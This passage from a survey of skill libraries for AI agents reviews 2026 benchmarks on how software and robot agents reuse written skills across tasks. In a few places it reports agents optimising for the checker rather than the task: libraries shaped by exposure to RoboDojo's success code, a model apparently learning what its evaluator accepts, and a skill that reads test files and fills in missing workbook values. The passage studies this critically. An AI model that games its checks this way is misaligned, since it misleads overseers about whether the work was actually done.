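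Baxter's network has some protection against this because each task has its own last layer, which can make exceptions to what the shared layers provide. If a library gives every task the same text, somebody has to discover the exceptions and write them into it. Baxter warns that even with separate last layers, treating too many tasks as related can make learning worse.

Better retrieval wouldn't prevent most of these failures. Only 2 of the 125 failed runs in the study involved a skill that the agent shouldn't have applied at all. In 82, the skill was on topic but led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out. For example, one task was to write a search program with several settings that users could change, including those of the language model. The skill's example covered the other settings but not the model's, and the agent copied the omission. In another 24, the agent did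 plausible work but put it in the wrong place, often by following a project's usual folder layout instead of the path given in the task.

These counts don't measure how common negative transfer is, because Dong, Gao and colleagues searched specifically for failures. Only 38 of the 125 come from comparisons with an agent that had no skill. In the other 87, the agent succeeded with a different skill, so it might have failed without any skill.

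## Measured transfer in software agents

To measure how often skills from earlier tasks help with later ones, a benchmark must have agents attempt the same later tasks with and without the skills, and it must be known how the later tasks relate to the earlier ones. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) tests the closest transfer, in which an agent uses a skill on other instances of the task the skill was written for. Four other benchmarks from 2026 test transfer to less similar tasks, ranging from larger versions of the same job to loosely related work in one profession.

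### The raw-trajectory control

Doing better than an agent with no memory doesn't show that an agent has formed a reusable procedure. Suppose an agent fills in a few travel forms, writes a skill, and then does better on a sales report than an agent with no memory. The skill may contain a reusable procedure, but the gain could also come from knowing which folder holds the files, what an accepted workbook looks like, and which mistakes the checker caught. An agent could learn these details just by reading the old trajectories.

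The raw-trajectory control tests this by giving another agent the records of the earlier trials instead of the skill. If this agent does equally well on the later tasks, writing the skill did not raise the success rate, although a short skill may still be quicker to read than a long log. If it does better, the skill left out something useful. Wang, Mao and colleagues had already seen a hint of the first outcome on WebArena, where lightly cleaned trajectories worked as well as carefully written workflows.

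### Larger and smaller versions of one task

The tasks are most alike in *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026). It has 126 tasks in 21 families, and tasks in a family differ mainly in size. For example, an agent might have to compile entries on three dog breeds with three tool calls each, or on five breeds with five calls each. The skills are short programs that chain tool calls. A checker rejects programs that don't parse or that return mostly empty or zero fields.

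To test transfer, Chen and colleagues had an agent write skills on tasks at one level of difficulty, then supplied those skills, without changing them, for tasks at another level. They compared token use only on tasks that the agent solved both with and without the skills.

| Model | Skills from | Used on | Solved without | Solved with | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easy | Hard | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 | −19% |
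| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard | Easy | 60 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard | Hard | 20 of 21 | 20 of 21 | −76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy | Hard | 16 of 21 | 19 of 21 | −41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard | Easy | 55 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard | Hard | 16 of 21 | 21 of 21 | −42% |

In the hard-to-hard test, the agent repeated the same hard tasks, according to the caption of the results table. The paper's text describes the test as transfer to different hard tasks, but each family has only one. Claude's 76 percent saving therefore comes from repetition, and it falls to 19 percent when the skills come from easier tasks. Gemini's savings vary much less.

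This comparison has no raw-trajectory control, so the extra successes could come from any kind of experience. Experience alone is a harder explanation for the token savings, because reading old logs uses tokens, while replacing a chain of calls with a program saves them.

Chen and colleagues also let skills call other skills, as Voyager does. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90 percent with simple skills to 79 percent with nested ones. In one failure, a skill returned a dog breed's profile with a missing field, which crashed the skill that called it and then the one above that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96 percent of tasks with nested skills, but used about 0.63 million tokens per task instead of 0.40 million.

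### The same workflow in another business

*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. Tasks in the same family follow the same sequence of operations but cover different subjects. In one family, the agent adds weighted risk formulas to Excel workbooks about hospitals, ports or cloud services. Each task involves reading the workbook, finding the right cells, writing formulas and checking the result.

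The agent starts each task family with an empty library and works from easier tasks to harder ones. After each task, the model reads the trajectory and a description of the errors the verifier found, then adds, rewrites or deletes skill files. The comparison agent attempts the same tasks without skills.

| Model | Solved without skills | Solved with skills | Tasks that used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
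| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 60.8% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 55.4% | 73% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 44.6% | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.3% | 36.7% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.1% | 36.7% | 81% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | 33% |
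| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.7% | 24.1% | 67% |

The average gain was 1.8 percentage points. Six models improved and four got worse, but four of those ten changes were a difference of only one task. Frequent use of skills did not guarantee improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex used them the most and lost six points, while Claude Opus 4.6 used them in under half of its tasks and gained the most. Zhao and colleagues found that most models could write a skill, but differed in whether they could recognise and repair a bad one. Once a wrong skill was in the library, the error often carried over to later tasks.

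In a raw-trajectory control, Claude Opus 4.6 had the full history of earlier tasks in its prompt. It solved 51.0 percent of tasks (the paper's appendix gives 47.4 percent in one place), well below its score with no memory. For this model, at least, the skills provided a benefit that the full history did not.

One of its published skills shows what that might be. Like the most common lesson in Trace2Skill, it deals with formulas that have no calculated values when the checker opens the workbook. It includes a script that inserts the missing values, and it tells the agent to read the test file, if there is one, before writing any formulas. The script's documentation mentions lookups and statistics, but the code can only work out formulas that copy another cell.

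### Tasks that a simple procedure won't solve

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because its later tasks are designed to expose shallow skills. It has 180 tasks in six environments: code, software interfaces, data, documents, research and communication. Each environment has five families of six tasks.

One of the data families is about joining tables. The agent learns on three tasks. It merges customer profiles with orders, then matches population to GDP when city names differ slightly, then averages students' course loads when each student appears in many rows. It can revise its skills along the way. The library is then frozen for three more tasks:

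- **Changed context:** the agent has to compare product sales in two years, and the request doesn't mention that this requires a join.
- **Misleading shortcut:** the agent has to total each user's spending, but the obvious column to join on is the wrong one.
- **Composition:** the agent has to combine three messy sources, which also takes a skill from the family on cleaning up data types.

Within an environment, the agent can use skills from all five families, so the composition tasks partly test transfer between families. The agent starts the next environment with an empty library.

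In the raw-trajectory control, the agent gets up to three records from the same family. A program shortens each record to the first four events, the last eight and any errors, and removes the model's reasoning. The table averages ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the first column, agents with skills or records repeat the three learning tasks after the library is frozen, while the agent without skills attempts them once.

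| What the agent had | Learning tasks | All frozen tasks | Shortcuts | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 40.1% | 34.7% | 43.7% | 22.0% |
| Own skills, revised after failures | 44.1% | 32.1% | 38.3% | 21.0% |
| Own skills, revised after every task | 43.1% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 23.7% |
| Raw trajectories | 48.2% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 25.7% |

Revising skills after failures raised success on the old tasks by 4 points but lowered it on the new ones by 2.6 points. Testing only the old tasks would have made the skills look effective. Revising after every task removed the loss but left almost no gain.

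The agents with raw trajectories did best in every column. Their lead on the learning tasks isn't surprising, since they were reading records of those same tasks. On the frozen tasks, they beat the agents without skills by 2.9 points, or fewer than three of the 90 tasks that each model attempted. The advantage is small, but it came from the same experience that produced the skills. The agents with raw trajectories also did best at composition, even though they saw records from only one family. Lei and colleagues conclude that writing the skills discards details that agents could have used.

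An average across tasks can hide gains on some and losses on others. With skills revised after every task, GPT-5.2-Codex improved from 40 to 50 percent on tasks with a changed context but fell from 53 to 43 percent on tasks with misleading shortcuts. The skills may have helped it recognise familiar kinds of problems but also made it more likely to accept the obvious answer.

Skills that people had refined did no better. Lei and colleagues supplied one for each family, which covered the basic case but deliberately left out the harder ones. Used without revision, these skills lowered success on the frozen tasks by 2.4 points on average and hurt seven of the ten models. Curated skills helped on SkillsBench, so an incomplete skill may be worse than none when later tasks depend on what it omits.

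Success depended far more on the environment than on the type of memory. Average success on frozen tasks differed by 42.1 points between the easiest and hardest environments, but by only 5.4 points between the best and worst types of memory. In the communication environment, no agent solved any composition task under any condition.

### Loosely related work in one profession

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most varied tasks, covering healthcare, law, finance, mathematics and office work. Each domain has 100 tasks from existing benchmarks, ordered from easier to harder so that earlier tasks can prepare the agent for later ones. A finance agent, for example, starts with basic calculations and goes on to market analysis and strategy.

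Guan and colleagues measured how related the tasks are. A language model listed the core skills that each task requires, without seeing where the task came in the sequence. On average, earlier tasks had required 35.5 percent of a task's core skills. The figure ranges from 27 to 45 percent depending on how closely two descriptions must match to count as the same skill.

The study then compared an agent that starts afresh on every task with one that works through the tasks in sequence, keeping its earlier context, the evaluator's feedback and a skill library. Each task has a score between 0 and 1, and the gains are averages over three models.

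| Domain | Core skills already required earlier | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 23.2% | 0.149 |
| Law | 29.8% | 0.058 |
| Finance | 36.6% | 0.076 |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 0.052 |
| Office | 46.2% | 0.054 |

Healthcare tasks share the fewest skills but show by far the largest gain, whereas gains from reusing skills should be larger where tasks share more of them. Much of the healthcare gain comes from GPT-5.3-Codex, which improved from 32 to 86 percent on questions with one exact answer. It reached the same 86 percent when it kept its context and feedback but couldn't write skills. It may have learned from the feedback what kind of answer the evaluator accepts.

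Guan and colleagues compared agents with and without skill-writing, using two models in three domains. The average score was 0.469 for agents that started afresh, 0.585 for agents with context and feedback, and 0.582 for agents with context, feedback and skills. Adding skills to the record of past work therefore did not raise the average score. The experiment did not test whether skills can replace that record, because the agents with skills also kept their context.

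The effect of skills depended on the type of task, though. On questions with one exact answer, skills raised scores in five of six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded, agents without skills did better in five of six comparisons. A fixed procedure seems to help when the output has to be exact but hinder when there are many good answers.

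None of the four benchmarks tests a library from one domain in another with a different workflow. Zhao and colleagues empty the library between families to keep retrieval errors out of the results, and Lei and colleagues empty it between environments. Trace2Skill's table questions come closer to such a test, but they use the same spreadsheet tools as the tasks that produced the skill.

### Why the controls disagree

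Raw records beat skills in SkillEvolBench, did much worse than skills in SkillFlow, and made skills unnecessary on average in ContinualSkillBench. One likely reason for the difference is the length of the records. SkillEvolBench gave the agent at most three shortened records, all from the right family, while SkillFlow gave it the full history, which covers seven or eight tasks by the end of a family. An agent may use a short, relevant record well but struggle with a long one.

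The later tasks also differ. In SkillFlow they follow the same workflow as the earlier ones, so a summary of that workflow contains most of what the agent needs, while in SkillEvolBench they depend on exceptions, which a summary is likely to drop. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 8.4 points from its own skills on SkillFlow and nothing from skills revised after every task on SkillEvolBench. None of these experiments varied only the length of the records or only the kind of later task, so neither explanation is established.

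### Stronger models

A common objection to skill libraries is that better models will need them less because they already know most of what a library contains. SkillCraft partly supports this. In its main experiment, where agents build their skills as they go, GLM-4.7 went from 91 to 108 solved tasks out of 126, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 76 to 87. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only two, but it had little room to improve because it started at 119, or 94 percent.

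Claude used 71 percent fewer tokens with skills, and GPT-5.2 used 79 percent fewer. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models save more, citing a correlation of 0.53 between success rate and the number of turns saved. With only eight models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.1 also solved 93 percent of tasks without skills but saved only 11 percent of its tokens with them. Much of the saving may come from reuse within a single task, since agents called each skill three to five times on average, which matches the three to five items in each task.

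On SkillFlow, a model's score without skills hardly predicts how much it gains from them (the correlation is about 0.03). The highest-scoring model gained the most, but the second-weakest gained the next most. In SkillEvolBench, the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse with seven of the nine kinds of memory, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with seven. In ContinualSkillBench, the strongest of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the least from working in sequence, and the much weaker GPT-4o gained the second most.

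Ability may have two opposite effects, which would explain these mixed results. A stronger model has less to learn from a library, but it also writes and repairs skills better. Chen and colleagues separated skill writing from skill use by having four models exchange skills on eight hard tasks. With skills written by Claude, all four models solved every task and used 54 to 81 percent fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, token use ranged from 18 percent lower to 48 percent higher.

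A good set of skills doesn't help every model that receives it. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), four models used a package refined through experience on SkillFlow tasks. GPT-OSS-20B scored 10.2 points higher than it did with the package's starting version, while none of the other three gained more than 2. Size doesn't explain the difference, because those three included a 9-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter one.

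## Measured transfer in robots

Experiments on skill transfer are smaller in robots than in software, largely because each trial takes so long. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent controlled a robot arm in tasks such as opening a drawer and folding a towel. Without stored skills, successful trials took an average of 20 minutes on easy tasks and 27 on hard ones. At 20 minutes each, the 200 trials that Trace2Skill uses for a domain would occupy one arm for almost three days, and the 28,800 trials behind SAGE would take more than a year.

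### Resets, checks and commands

Difficult tasks need many trials before the first success. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) had agents develop control programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot. The first complete success took from 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped object to a target position. Ten days of work on plugging in an Ethernet cable didn't produce a program that could succeed without an agent's help.

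After each trial, the robot or a person has to put the objects back. Some of Wang and colleagues' programs include this step, for example by taking apart the tower they have just built, which makes each cycle longer. In other experiments, people do it. Simulators avoid this work and can return to saved states, which a real robot cannot do. Li and colleagues cite a simulated benchmark on which an agent's success rate rose from 28 to 53 percent when it could reset without limit and return to saved states.

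It is also harder to tell whether a trial succeeded on a robot. In Wang and colleagues' tic-tac-toe task, the robot's checker rejected a correct move because two touching rings looked like one in the camera image. The agent opened the image and fixed the detector, and the measured error fell from 80.6 to 5.7 millimetres without the robot moving. If the agent had trusted the checker, it might have rewritten a motion that already worked.

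Finally, a robot skill depends on the basic commands and the body it was written for. Li and colleagues describe RECENT, a system that moves skills to new robots by rewriting only the lines of code specific to the body. This succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when a model rewrote the whole skill. Skills can also serve as guidance for an agent controlling a different robot. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system of coding agents that learn mostly in simulation, gave skills from one type of arm to an agent controlling a real two-armed robot. Without guidance, that agent used 335 million tokens on pushing and pulling a drawer and never produced a working program. With guidance, it used 82 million and succeeded in 11 of 20 trials.

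### RoboSkill

Xie and colleagues' system, RoboSkill, treats finding missing information as a separate small task. In one example, the agent failed to pick up a packet of cream cheese and suspected that it had the wrong table height. The depth camera's reading was uncertain, so the agent lowered the gripper until it touched the table, measured a height of about 0.446 metres, and used that figure in its next grasp.

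When the task ends, the same agent reviews the record and writes a skill. Its text covers the strategy, when it applies and what went wrong in failed attempts, and its code keeps useful procedures, such as the script that finds the table by touch. The skill also includes the full trajectory, a short description and a few images. RoboSkill builds skills from successful runs but, unlike Voyager, has no separate check before storing them. For a new task, the agent reads the descriptions, picks up to three skills and adapts them to the scene.

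The main test uses LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks such as putting two cans in a basket. The agents learned each task from one starting arrangement and attempted it from four others, which gives 40 attempts per agent. They could reset the scene and try again, so the table counts only successes before the first reset.

| Agent | No skills | Skill from the same task | Up to three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
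| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 67.5% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the skill for the same task, which adds 18 percentage points on average across the four agents. Letting the agents also use skills from other tasks adds only 2.5 points on average. Three agents gained 5.0 to 12.5 points from this option, or two to five attempts out of 40, while Sol lost 15.

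Xie and colleagues caution that the number of skills and their content change together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience from other tasks. Astra also chose only the same-task skill for three of the ten tasks, so skills from other tasks can't have helped it there. When a fixed rule chose the extra skills instead, three of the four agents did worse than with the same-task skill alone. Opus 5 reached only 62.5 percent, although it got the same skills as before on half of the tasks. Either the choice of skills matters a great deal on the other half, or much of the difference is chance.

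A cleaner test gave two agents one skill from a different task and none from the task itself. Some task pairs were similar, such as putting cans in a basket and putting cheese and butter in a basket. Others had less in common, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and putting a book in a caddy. Sol's success rate before the first reset rose from 30 to 44 percent over 50 attempts, while Opus 5's fell from 60 to 56 percent. Both agents finished faster. Opus 5's average time fell from 77 to 44 minutes, but this includes failed attempts, which an agent can end early.

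The real-arm trials did not test transfer between tasks, because the agent used only skills from the same task. With those skills, Astra succeeded in 113 of 120 trials, compared with 103 without them. It improved or stayed level on 11 of the 12 tasks, but its successes at pulling a string out of a needle fell from seven in ten trials to five.

### Eight new tasks for PyRUA-REAL

Wang and colleagues' agents keep facts about the robot and its workspace, notes on earlier attempts, and working code. One agent reads the facts and notes to choose an approach, and another adapts the code and runs the trials. In the one clear case of reuse between physical tasks, the agent was learning to put disks on a peg and worked out how to push a disk it couldn't grasp to a place where it could pick it up. It later used the same technique on tic-tac-toe pieces.

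Agents wrote programs for eight new tasks, and their average success was 40.0 percent with a library of basic skills from earlier tasks and 21.3 percent without it. The tasks share their names with tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, so this was probably not a test on the real robot. The last column of the next table comes from a different experiment in the same paper and roughly indicates how hard each task is for these agents.

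| Task | Gain from the library | Success in the other experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sort objects by a verbal instruction | +50 points | 25.0% |
| Assemble a stacking toy | +50 | not included |
| Imitate a sorting sequence | +30 | 28.9% |
| Pick up a requested object | +10 | 0.0% |
| Make toast | +10 | 28.9% |
| Fill an egg holder | 0 | 0.0% |
| Push a T-shaped object | 0 | 52.3% |
| Swap blocks | 0 | 68.2% |

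Wang and colleagues don't explain why three tasks gained nothing. The type of movement could be one reason for pushing a T, where grasping skills are little use. That explanation seems less likely for filling an egg holder and swapping blocks, which both involve picking things up, as the tasks with the largest gains do.

Task difficulty fits the gains somewhat better. In the other experiment, the agents could already solve two of the three tasks more than half the time and never solved the third. Among tasks of known difficulty, the largest gains are on those in between, where an agent can do part of the work and a good grasping routine might supply the rest. *SEAR* (2026), another study of robot agents that write their own libraries, shows a similar pattern. Where a model could solve between 30 and 80 percent of a group of tasks without a library, having one lowered its score in only one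 case. The link to difficulty is only a guess, because it rests on eight tasks and on difficulty figures from a separate experiment. The gains are also all multiples of ten, as they would be with ten trials per task, so the two smallest may each be a single extra success.

### Carrying a library to another benchmark

In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) moved skill libraries between simulated benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra controls the robot, using a library of functions it can call and notes that always appear in its prompt. A second model revises the library after every five trials. In one version, the second model sees full trajectories and whether each trial succeeded. In the other, which Huang and colleagues call criteria exposure, it also sees a score for each trial and the code that decides success.

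This matters because the success criteria often don't match the instructions. Huang and colleagues found a mismatch in 20 of RoboDojo's 42 tasks. One of these tasks requires the robot to press a blue button exactly twice, which the instruction doesn't mention. On 16 such tasks, libraries written with criteria exposure succeeded in 51.6 percent of trials, and the others in 27.8 percent. Huang and colleagues then judged the same trials by criteria that follow the instructions, and the figures became 45.0 and 47.2 percent. Much of what criteria exposure added was therefore about passing the check. (Mismatched criteria don't explain PyRUA-REAL's results, because they affect swapping blocks, which gained nothing, but also making toast, which gained ten points.)

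To test transfer, Huang and colleagues condensed the libraries from ten tasks into one set of general rules and functions, then tried the set on tasks that had not contributed to it. They also adapted it to the commands of two other benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa365.

| New tasks | Library from | Empty library | Success only | Criteria exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | RoboDojo | 65 of 200 | 80 | 71 |
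| LIBERO-PRO | RoboDojo | 45 of 60 | 48 | 46 |
| RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | 22 of 100 | 24 | 24 |
| RoboCasa365 | Other RoboCasa365 tasks | 22 of 100 | 33 | 29 |

Libraries from the same benchmark helped, while those from another benchmark made almost no difference. One of the three reasons Huang and colleagues give is that the agent almost never called functions imported from another benchmark. On RoboCasa365, it called them in none of 200 trials, but called functions from RoboCasa365's own libraries in 158 of 200. This can't be the whole explanation, because even within RoboDojo the agent used the more successful library's functions in only 5 percent of trials. Most of that library's benefit probably came from its notes.

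The second reason is that the imported libraries covered the wrong problems. RoboDojo's tasks take place at a table, while most RoboCasa365 tasks involve doors, knobs, drawers or racks and require the robot to move its base, which none of the source tasks had involved. The libraries built within RoboCasa365 covered how to position the base in front of a door and swing the door around its hinge. The agent's measurements were also less accurate on RoboCasa365, where its estimates of an object's height were off by 2 to 8 centimetres. On RoboDojo it had learned to measure positions to the millimetre.

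Third, LIBERO-PRO left little room for improvement. The agent solved 188 of 200 trials with an empty library, so Huang and colleagues tested only the six tasks it didn't always solve. When they split those trials into two halves, each library's results differed between the halves by more than the gain from using it.

Two rules from the RoboDojo libraries show the difference between a useful lesson and a harmful one. Both libraries drew on trials in which the gripper had closed on nothing. The model that saw only success found that the default command let the fingers close before they reached the object, and wrote a rule to open them fully on every approach. With this rule, Astra solved 19 of 20 trials of a new task that involves picking up a thin disc, compared with 14 without a library. The model with criteria exposure missed the cause. Its library also included a rule to re-measure positions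 to within a millimetre before most actions. In a task that involves inserting tubes in a rack, this re-measuring used almost a quarter of the action limit, and Astra solved 6 of 20 trials with the library, compared with 12 without one.

Huang and colleagues inferred these explanations from the notes and from counts of what the agent did, and haven't tested them by removing individual rules. They also condensed each library only once, so another attempt might produce a better or worse library.

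### Shared picking data

The clearest test of transfer between tasks on real hardware is in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where each skill is a neural network trained on human demonstrations of one short movement, such as picking up a cube. SkillPlug, which extracts skills from existing robot data, also aims to reduce the number of demonstrations a new task needs. Both systems store skills as weights, so their results apply only indirectly to written skill libraries.

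Rui and colleagues use skills to correct a separate network that attempts the whole task. When one model detects signs that this network is about to fail, a vision-language model chooses a skill to take over. Once the problem seems solved, the network resumes control. If the task succeeds, the network trains on the corrections. Over several rounds it learns to avoid its old mistakes, and in the final tests it works without the skills.

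To test whether skills carry over to a new object, Rui and colleagues trained a network to pick up a soft sponge. With ten demonstrations, it succeeded 5 percent of the time. When the network had first trained on 150 demonstrations of picking up cubes, the same ten sponge demonstrations brought it to 70 percent. With 30 sponge demonstrations, the cube data saved collecting almost 30 more. The cube data already existed for another task. If someone had collected it only to save work later, they would need more than five new objects like the sponge to make up for the 150 demonstrations.

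The sponge skill then helped with a longer task, in which the robot picks up the sponge, wipes a bowl and puts the sponge away. Rui and colleagues prepared all three skills from the network trained on cubes, using 10 new demonstrations each for picking and placing and 50 for wiping. With corrections from these skills, the main network's success rate in test trials rose from 45 to 100 percent. Skills prepared without the cube data needed more new demonstrations, and the main network took one round longer to reach 100 percent with them. Rui and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so a one-round difference is weak evidence of faster learning, though the sponge-picking result is harder to attribute to luck.

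### What carries over

The four studies suggest that experience from other tasks tends to help when the new task uses the same robot and commands in similar surroundings. The evidence for written skills is modest. With a skill from another task, RoboSkill's two agents succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts instead of 45, and Huang and colleagues' better library added 15 successes in 200 trials. Either result could be due to chance, though PyRUA-REAL also found a gain on average. *ASPIRE* found a larger gain. It tested libraries built from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short simulated tasks on ten longer ones, without retries or further learning. Average success rose from about 5 percent with an empty library to 30 percent with the largest.

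Much of what transfers seems to be knowledge of the robot and its commands, such as how to keep the gripper open. That would explain why libraries lose their value on another benchmark. Li and colleagues cite further evidence from EmbodiedEvo, a system that stores code and lessons. When the system had not practiced the new task, experience from related tasks raised its success rate by 14.7 points, and experience from mismatched tasks by 16.7 points. If the agent were mainly reusing solutions, related tasks should have helped more.

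Libraries can also preserve details that apply only to old tasks. In *SEAR*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46.9 percent of a benchmark's 105 tasks without a library, 42.4 percent with its own and 60.6 percent with one written by Opus. In the failures the researchers inspected, the agent reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in the new scene. Sol also lost 15 points when it could choose extra skills in RoboSkill, perhaps for the same reason.

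None of the four studies compares skills with raw records of the same experience, which often matched or beat skills in software. EmbodiedEvo makes this comparison. Its agent succeeded in 30.2 percent of trials with organised skills and lessons and in 29.8 percent with the raw history, but the estimated cost of each trial was 53 percent lower with the skills and lessons.

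## What gets harder as a library grows

An agent with ten skills can read all ten descriptions before every task. At about 100 tokens each, 10,000 descriptions would take a million tokens, so a large library needs a search that shows the agent only a few of them. Each new skill can then displace a better one from the search results. As the library grows, it also gets harder to notice that two skills do the same job, that one is out of date, or that an edit has broken a procedure that used to work.

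### The right skill doesn't turn up

Searching for the right skill gets less reliable as a library grows. Suppose each unrelated skill has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking above the right one. With 100 unrelated skills in the library, the right one comes first about nine times in ten. With 10,000, an average of ten outrank it, and a search that returns the top five nearly always misses it. Voyager's search rarely missed the right skill, but its libraries were small.

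Requests and skill descriptions also tend to use different words. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out Oslo's March receipts" may never mention the travel form. In SAGE, the agent did worse when it searched for functions that resembled the request than when it had no library. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SkillRouter that retrieves candidates and then reranks them using the full text of each skill. The full text can help when two spreadsheet skills have almost the same description but their instructions make clear which one covers the travel form.

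Luo and colleagues' own system, Skill-Uni, changes the query instead. The model describes a skill that would help, and the search uses that description as its query, much as Voyager searches with advice drafted by GPT-3.5. Reinforcement learning then trains the same model both to write these descriptions and to use the skills the search returns. Only a correct final answer is rewarded, because a skill other than the expected one may work just as well. Skill-Uni improved on the untrained Qwen3-4B by an average of 66.6 percent across five benchmarks, and on the untrained LLaMA 3.1 8B by 34.8 percent. These gains include everything the models learned in training, not only how to search.

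Better search helps only partly, because an agent can find the right skill and still apply it badly. When Luo and colleagues compared several search methods against simple word matching, only part of the improvement in finding skills carried over to completed tasks.

Searching a larger library also takes longer. In *SkillLens*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) started an agent with a quarter of a skill library and then with all of it. Total retrieval time rose from 18 to 59 minutes, and the main agent used 23 percent more tokens. This is a mild form of Minton's utility problem.

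### A similar skill turns up instead

Yu and colleagues also cite *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), which found that skill use becomes fragile when agents search large, noisy collections or get skills that only partly match the task. When a skill for last year's travel template matches a request as closely as the skill for the current template, an agent can use their past results to tell them apart.

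*Selm* gives every skill a utility between 0 and 1 based on how earlier tasks went. It then ranks the skills in the right category by a weighted sum and shows the agent the top three:

score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × utility

If the old template's skill has a relevance of 0.9 and a utility of 0.3, it scores 0.54. The current skill, with 0.8 for both, scores 0.80 and ranks higher. After each round of tasks, Selm recalculates the utility of the skills it retrieved:

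new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average reward

A skill with a utility of 0.8 drops to 0.48 after one round in which all its tasks fail, and to 0.29 after two. On a spreadsheet benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.5 percent of problems when the ranking included utility and 49.2 percent when it did not.

Unlike TrackRL, Selm measures the outcomes of the tasks a skill is retrieved for, not the skill's contribution to them. A useless skill will therefore have an excellent record if the search returns it mainly for easy tasks.

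Sometimes only part of a skill fits the task. SkillLens handles this by storing skills in four layers, from general policies to strategies, procedures and single actions. A model then decides whether to keep each piece the search returns, break it into smaller pieces, rewrite it or skip it. For the travel form, it could break up a skill written for the sales report, keep the step on recalculating, rewrite the rule about rows and skip the instructions for charts.

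In Yu and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, the household game, SkillLens solved 70 of 140 tasks (50.0 percent), compared with 66 (47.1 percent) for each of two other skill libraries and 63 (45.0 percent) for the same agent without skills. Yu and colleagues report 51.3 percent for SkillLens, but that figure is the unweighted average of its success rates on six task types, whereas their other three figures count every task equally.

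The saving in computation is more convincing. On a benchmark of locating bugs in code, SkillLens used 16 million tokens to update its library. A version that rewrote every part of a partly matching skill used 116 million, and one that rewrote only the top level used 78 million. The three were almost equally accurate, though SkillLens was slightly better at picking the right module on its first guess and slightly worse at picking the right function.

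### The agent doesn't open the skill

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to old tasks as the library grows. It has separate parts for growing sets of tools, skills and specialist agents. The skill part covers customer service, human resources, IT support and a mixed set of software tasks. For the three business areas, Ke and colleagues moved the step-by-step procedures from the agent's standing instructions into separate skills, then used keywords to identify which skills each task needs.

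The skills come out in stages, starting with those that the most tasks need. In human resources, the library has two skills at first, then four, then ten. A task enters the benchmark at the first stage where all its skills are available, so it always needs at least one skill introduced at that stage. The agent attempts the same task again at later stages with a larger library. If it starts failing a task it used to solve, either the extra skills caused the failure or the runs differed by chance.

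Ke and colleagues ran two evaluations. In the deployment evaluation, the agent starts each stage with no memory of earlier ones. In the adaptation evaluation, it practises on separate tasks at each stage and carries forward what it learned, for instance as notes or revised instructions.

The deployment results look contradictory. The paper's opening summary gives a 13.8 percent loss from growing the skill library, but the main results barely change when the agent gets the whole library instead of only the skills its task needs.

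| Agent | Tasks | Task's own skills | Whole library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | Business | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | Mixed software | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Business | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Mixed software | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The table averages over all tasks, while the loss compares results on older tasks alone, between the stage when they were added and the last stage. In the table, gains on new tasks could therefore offset losses on old ones. The losses are also relative, so an agent that solves 18.9 percent of tasks and loses 13.8 percent of its successes drops by 2.6 percentage points.

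That still doesn't explain the headline figure of 13.8 percent, because the largest loss on old tasks in a later table of the same paper is 4.0 percent for skills. No table contains the 13.8 percent figure, and Ke and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. It may come from a single area or stage. The detailed results support a small loss at most.

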